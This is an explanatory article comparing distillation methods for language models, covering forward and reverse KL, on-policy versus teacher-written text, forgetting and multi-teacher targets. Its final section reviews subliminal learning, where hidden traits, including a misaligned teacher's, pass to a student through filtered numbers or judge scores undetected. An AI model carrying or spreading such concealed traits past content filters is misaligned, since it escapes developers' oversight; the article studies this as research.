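The forward-KL gradient is never larger than 1. The reverse-KL gradient contains the student's probability for the token as a factor, so it almost vanishes when that probability is very low, however high the teacher's probability is. It also contains a log-ratio with no upper limit. The table gives the size of each gradient for a two-token vocabulary.

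| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 3.45 |

The second row is typical of the teacher's text early in training, which contains many tokens that the student would be unlikely to choose. In this row, the forward KL gives a training signal 13 times as strong as the reverse KL does. On the student's text, the two models usually disagree about tokens to which the student assigns a high probability and the teacher a low one, and the reverse KL gives a strong signal on these tokens.

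Piskorz and colleagues also prove a general limit on how much the sampler affects the forward-KL update. If a parameter change can move the logits only by a limited amount, changing the sampler changes the expected update at most in proportion to the difference between the two samplers' distributions over responses. No such limit holds for the reverse KL. Even if only 1% of responses change, the new ones may contain a token to which the student gives high probability and the teacher almost none, and the effect on the update grows without bound as the teacher's probability for that token shrinks. The limit does hold for the reverse KL if the log-ratios between student and teacher probabilities stay within a fixed range. These results concern a single update and don't establish which text produces the better model.

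### A controlled comparison

Distillation let Piskorz and colleagues change one thing at a time. Their main student was Llama 3.2 1B, and the teachers were copies of Llama 3.1 8B they had first trained on each task. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in medicine and science, and Countdown-3, a puzzle in which the model combines three numbers to reach a target. They tried the student's text and the teacher's text with both KL directions and two learning rates, and trained each combination three times for 150 updates. They repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student.

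Neither source of text had a consistent advantage. Averaged over the three tasks, the best accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Accuracy was 71–73% with the forward KL, regardless of the text or learning rate, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the reverse KL. One combination failed badly on the medical questions.

| KL direction | Learning rate | Student's text | Teacher's text |
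|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.00001 | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Forward | 0.00005 | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Reverse | 0.00001 | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Reverse | 0.00005 | 59.3% | 46.0% |

The 5.7% accuracy is an average over runs that differed widely. Part of the failure came from sampling the teacher's text at a low temperature, which makes the text less varied. A higher temperature raised accuracy to 27.0%, still far below the 69.3% reached with the student's text.

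The pattern held when the program estimated each KL from one sampled token instead of the full vocabulary. When Piskorz and colleagues removed the cap on gradient size, the reverse KL became much worse and the forward KL still worked. This is expected because the log-ratio is unbounded.

### Text between the student's and the teacher's

To see how gradually the effect sets in, they generated text from a range of samplers:

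$$\pi_\lambda(v)\propto\pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\,\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

At λ = 1 this is the student and at λ = −1 the teacher. Values beyond these exaggerate the tokens that one model prefers and the other doesn't. (For those values they changed the formula slightly, so that it wouldn't promote tokens that both models find unlikely.)

On Countdown-3 at the lower learning rate, accuracy with the forward KL stayed above 80% from λ = −2 to λ = 2 and varied by only 5.2 percentage points. The reverse KL did well on text close to the student's and worse as the text became more like the teacher's. It was unstable at the higher learning rate and sometimes collapsed.

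Runs with similar final accuracy can train very differently. When the student trained on its own text with the forward KL, its responses were largely incoherent for a while. After 10 to 20 updates, both models' predictions on parts of this text were close to uniform over the vocabulary, which is the only reason the KL was low there. The responses then recovered from their first tokens onwards, probably because better opening tokens gave the teacher a sensible prefix to continue.

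### Forgetting and the learning rate

Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting as the fall in average score on seven unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, code, instruction following, social reasoning and safety. At the lower learning rate, the average changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the text. With the forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting without reducing accuracy on the trained task.

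In a sweep of six learning rates on Countdown-3, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's at nearly every rate. With the Qwen student at the higher rate, forgetting generally increased as the training text became more like the student's own.

The share of parameters that hardly changed also depended mainly on the learning rate. It was 85–90% at the lower rate and 52–60% at the higher one. Earlier work had attributed such sparse updates to on-policy training. Piskorz and colleagues looked up the learning rates used to train the models in that work and found that the median was ten times as high for the supervised models as for those trained with reinforcement learning or preference losses.

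These results are compatible with those of *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*. In those experiments, changing the source of the answers also changed the target the model was trained towards, whereas here both kinds of text trained the student towards the same teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that supervised training forgets little when its target lies close to the original model. The distillation runs also drew fewer than two responses per training prompt on average, so the student had little opportunity to memorise particular texts. The models trained on stale answers in *Retaining by Doing* probably did memorise theirs.

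In supervised fine-tuning, the text is the target, so it matters again who wrote it. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on solutions to MATH problems, written either by the model itself or by a teacher, Qwen3-8B. Training on its own solutions gave the model higher scores on instruction following (41.7% against 38.8%) and general knowledge (63.3% against 61.0%), but a slightly lower score on a test of common sense. It also gave higher single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 problems (11.1% against 8.7%). With 64 attempts per problem, the model trained on the teacher's solutions solved more of them (46.7% against 41.7%), a difference of one or two problems out of 30.

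### Harder problems and longer responses

Training on the student's own text did help on harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues took students trained on Countdown-3 and tested them on a version with four numbers, without further training. With either KL direction, students trained on text close to their own scored 10–15% higher than those trained on text close to the teacher's. The Qwen models showed the same trend.

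The advantage didn't reliably last through further training. After 300 updates of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best models were ones that had learned from the teacher's text, although they had started near 0%. Students trained with the reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed.

The KL direction separately affected variety. On Countdown-3, the two directions gave similar accuracy on single attempts when the student wrote the text, but forward KL gave a clearly higher chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts.

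All the students were small, and the Llama teachers' responses averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. Small differences between the models can accumulate over longer responses, which might make the student's own text more valuable. Piskorz and colleagues tested this with Qwen models on mathematics problems where the teacher's responses averaged 622 tokens. Training on the student's text with the reverse KL gave the best accuracy on MATH-500. But they ran each setting only once and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test itself. Accuracy across the settings ranged only from 53.3% to 59.0%, compared with 53.1% before training. The learning rate still determined how much the student forgot.

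### How much each kind of text can teach

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) examines how many responses a learner needs to find a student with low reverse KL over whole responses. The learner picks from a finite set of possible students, possibly none of which matches the teacher exactly. At each position, the learner sees either the teacher's full distribution or only the teacher's probability for the token in the text.

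If the teacher's full distribution is available, training on the student's text and on the teacher's gives equally good guarantees. If only one probability is available at a time, the teacher's text still gives a comparable guarantee, but the student's text can require many more responses. The extra factor is at least of the order of m/log(em), where m is limited by the number of tokens, the number of possible students and how much the students can differ from the teacher. For m = 1,000, the factor is about 126, ignoring constants. The student's text can require more responses because the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens may show that each is a poor choice without identifying the token the teacher would have picked. The teacher's text contains the tokens it picked.

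This result is surprising because the reverse KL is an average over the student's text, so that text seems like the natural data to use. Liu and colleagues also show that common on-policy losses can get stuck. Suppose a bad student often reaches a situation that a good student would almost never reach but would handle very badly. On the bad student's text, the good student scores worse, so training keeps the bad one. Their remedy gives less weight to prefixes that the candidate student would rarely write and caps the loss of each response.

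These are worst-case results for a learner that can compare every candidate. Gradient descent on a network works differently, and in the experiments above the reverse KL did much worse on the teacher's text even with full distributions. The theory shows that the teacher's text contains enough information to minimise the reverse KL, but not that the usual update can extract it.

### Several teachers

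With more than one teacher, the KL direction changes the student's target. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a student that minimises its average divergence from several teachers. If the teachers are weighted equally, the best student under the forward KL is the ordinary average of their distributions over responses, while under the reverse KL it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one.

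The geometric mean can preserve one teacher's expertise better than the ordinary average. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 99% while three others give it 50%. The ordinary average gives the correct answer 62%, and the geometric mean gives it 76%. But a single misleading teacher can do far more damage under the geometric mean. If there are only two teachers, and one gives the correct answer 99% while the other gives it one in a million, the ordinary average is still 50%, but the geometric mean is 1%.

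Long responses create another problem for the geometric mean, because the probability of an opening depends on how closely the teachers agree about what follows. Suppose the geometric mean initially gives a correct opening 10 times the weight of a wrong one. The teachers' distributions are identical after the wrong opening but differ slightly after the correct one, so each later token multiplies the correct opening's weight by 0.98. Over 200 tokens these factors multiply to 0.018, which leaves the wrong opening with more than 5 times the weight of the correct one.

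Di and colleagues note that one can treat the reference model as a second teacher. Distillation from a single teacher with a KL penalty is then distillation from two teachers, and it can have the same weaknesses.

### Reported failures of on-policy distillation

Distillation on the student's text can work less well with a larger teacher than with a further-trained copy of the student. Zhao and colleagues used the reverse KL on the student's text to train three students on code or mathematics, in seven student–teacher pairs. Two teachers were copies of the student with further reinforcement learning. With these, the loss fell by 96% on average, and the students closed 71% and 77% of the accuracy gap. The other five teachers were larger models. With them, the final loss was only 25% lower on average, and the students closed between 13% and 48% of the gap.

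In the runs with larger teachers, the gradient became weak while much of the loss remained. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to know why. The two-token example shows one way this can happen. When the student gives a token probability 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the reverse KL is 2.22 but its gradient is only 0.067. Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses first did not solve the problem. A student can still learn a lot even if its loss plateaus, since the largest gain in the study, 22.8 percentage points, came from a larger teacher.

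The quality of the student's text can also limit what it learns. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the student on problems it often got wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the KL kept decreasing. If the student's text contains a mistake, the teacher predicts how such a text would continue, which may mean building on the mistake. The same program raised a weaker student's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.6% to 48.2% when the training problems were not selected for failure.

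The size of the harm is very uncertain. Much of the testing used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and accuracy changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points in three runs of one configuration. The eight configurations also share a model family and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

Reverse-KL training can also make a student overconfident. Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student using text the student generated. The teacher was highly uncertain at 18.5% of the tokens it generated for competition problems, compared with 6.8% for the student. Adding a forward-KL term at positions where the teacher was uncertain raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the size of the student.

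Some forms of the forward KL can still fail. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, computed it over only the teacher's most likely tokens to save memory. On the student's text, this reduced average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 41.3% to 1.4%, which they attribute to the error from ignoring the other tokens. The log-ratio reward raised average accuracy to 46.8%. The best result, 49.9%, came from using the log-ratio where the student's token was plausible under the teacher and the truncated forward KL elsewhere, with some openings written by the teacher. The robustness that Piskorz and colleagues found therefore seems to require a forward KL without this kind of error.

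### A teacher that reasons in Spanish

A student can pick up habits unrelated to the task. In another experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher to reason only in Spanish and gave it a worked solution to each science question. The 1.5-billion-parameter student saw neither the instruction nor the solution. After training, GPT-5 judged whether each of 1,000 student responses per setting was mainly in Spanish.

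The student kept mostly to English only when it was trained on its own text with the reverse KL. In the other settings, nearly all of its reasoning switched to Spanish. At the start of a response, the teacher gives high probability to a Spanish word that the student would almost never write. The forward KL produces a strong gradient toward that word, while the reverse KL produces a very weak one. Once the student has begun in English, the teacher probably continues in English too, so their predictions differ little. The teacher's own text is in Spanish from the beginning, and training on it taught the student to reason in Spanish even with the reverse KL.

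Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once, but their result fits what *Learning What to Imitate* found in ordinary mathematical solutions. Its "confident conflicts" are tokens to which the student assigns low probability while assigning high probability to a different token. They were common in the teacher's text and rare in the student's, and many were spaces, line breaks and formatting symbols. Much of what a student has to unlearn to imitate a teacher may therefore be style.

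### Traits that the text does not show

Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a teacher's text can carry traits that no reader would notice. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher, for example, that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything that refers to owls. A second copy of the original model trains on the remaining numbers and afterwards names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control model does.

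The effect depends on a shared starting point. Anthropic's post on the study states that the theorem behind it requires student and teacher to have the same initialisation. The reason follows from the second-order formula for the KL. Let the student start at parameters θ₀ and the teacher be at θ₀ + Δ, with Δ small. Near θ₀, both KL directions are approximately

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0-\Delta)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0-\Delta)$$

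where F is a matrix that depends on the training text and has no negative eigenvalues. The student's first step is along FΔ. Since Δ·FΔ is never negative, this step doesn't lead away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step, the student's step can only strengthen the same trait or leave it unchanged.

This covers only a small first step, and real training takes many steps. A shared starting point also isn't strictly necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a finding that traits can pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

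The argument doesn't depend on the teacher having written the text, so if it holds, traits can also pass to the student through text the student wrote. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this with students and teachers built from the same base model. Each student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. After about 5,000 samples, every student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than its control did. The median increase was between 0.09 and 0.31, depending on the animal, and with more samples it peaked at 0.16 to 0.43.

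Even a single score per response can be enough to pass a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote all the responses, and a judge model with a hidden trait gave each one a score based on the likelihood the judge assigned to it. The student acquired the trait through these scores. The paper also cites earlier work in which on-policy distillation passed on a misaligned teacher's traits.

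On-policy training with the reverse KL mostly kept the student from picking up Spanish, but it didn't keep out a love of owls, probably because the Spanish-speaking teacher was further from its student than the owl-loving teacher was. The Spanish-speaking teacher's predictions differed sharply from the student's at a few opening words, and the reverse KL gives such differences little weight. The owl-loving teacher was built from the student's own base model, so its predictions differed only slightly, but at many tokens. For such small differences, the two KL directions give almost the same update, and the student's text contains as many of them as the teacher's.
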